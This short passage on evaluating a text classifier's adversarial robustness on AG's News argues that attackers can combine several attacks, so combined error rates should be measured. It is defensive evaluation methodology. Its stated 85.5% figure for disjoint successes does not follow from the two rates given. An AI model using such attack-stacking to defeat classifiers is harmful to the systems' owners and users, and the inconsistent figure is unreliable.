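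Testing attacks separately can also understate the danger, because a real attacker can try several on the same input. On AG's News, the PAdvT classifier had an error rate of 49.5% under PCAA and 50.7% under the full search. Using both would raise the error rate to 85.5% if the two attacks succeeded on different articles, but leave it at 50.7% if they succeeded on the same ones. A defender can measure the combined error rate by counting an input as safe only if every attack on it fails.
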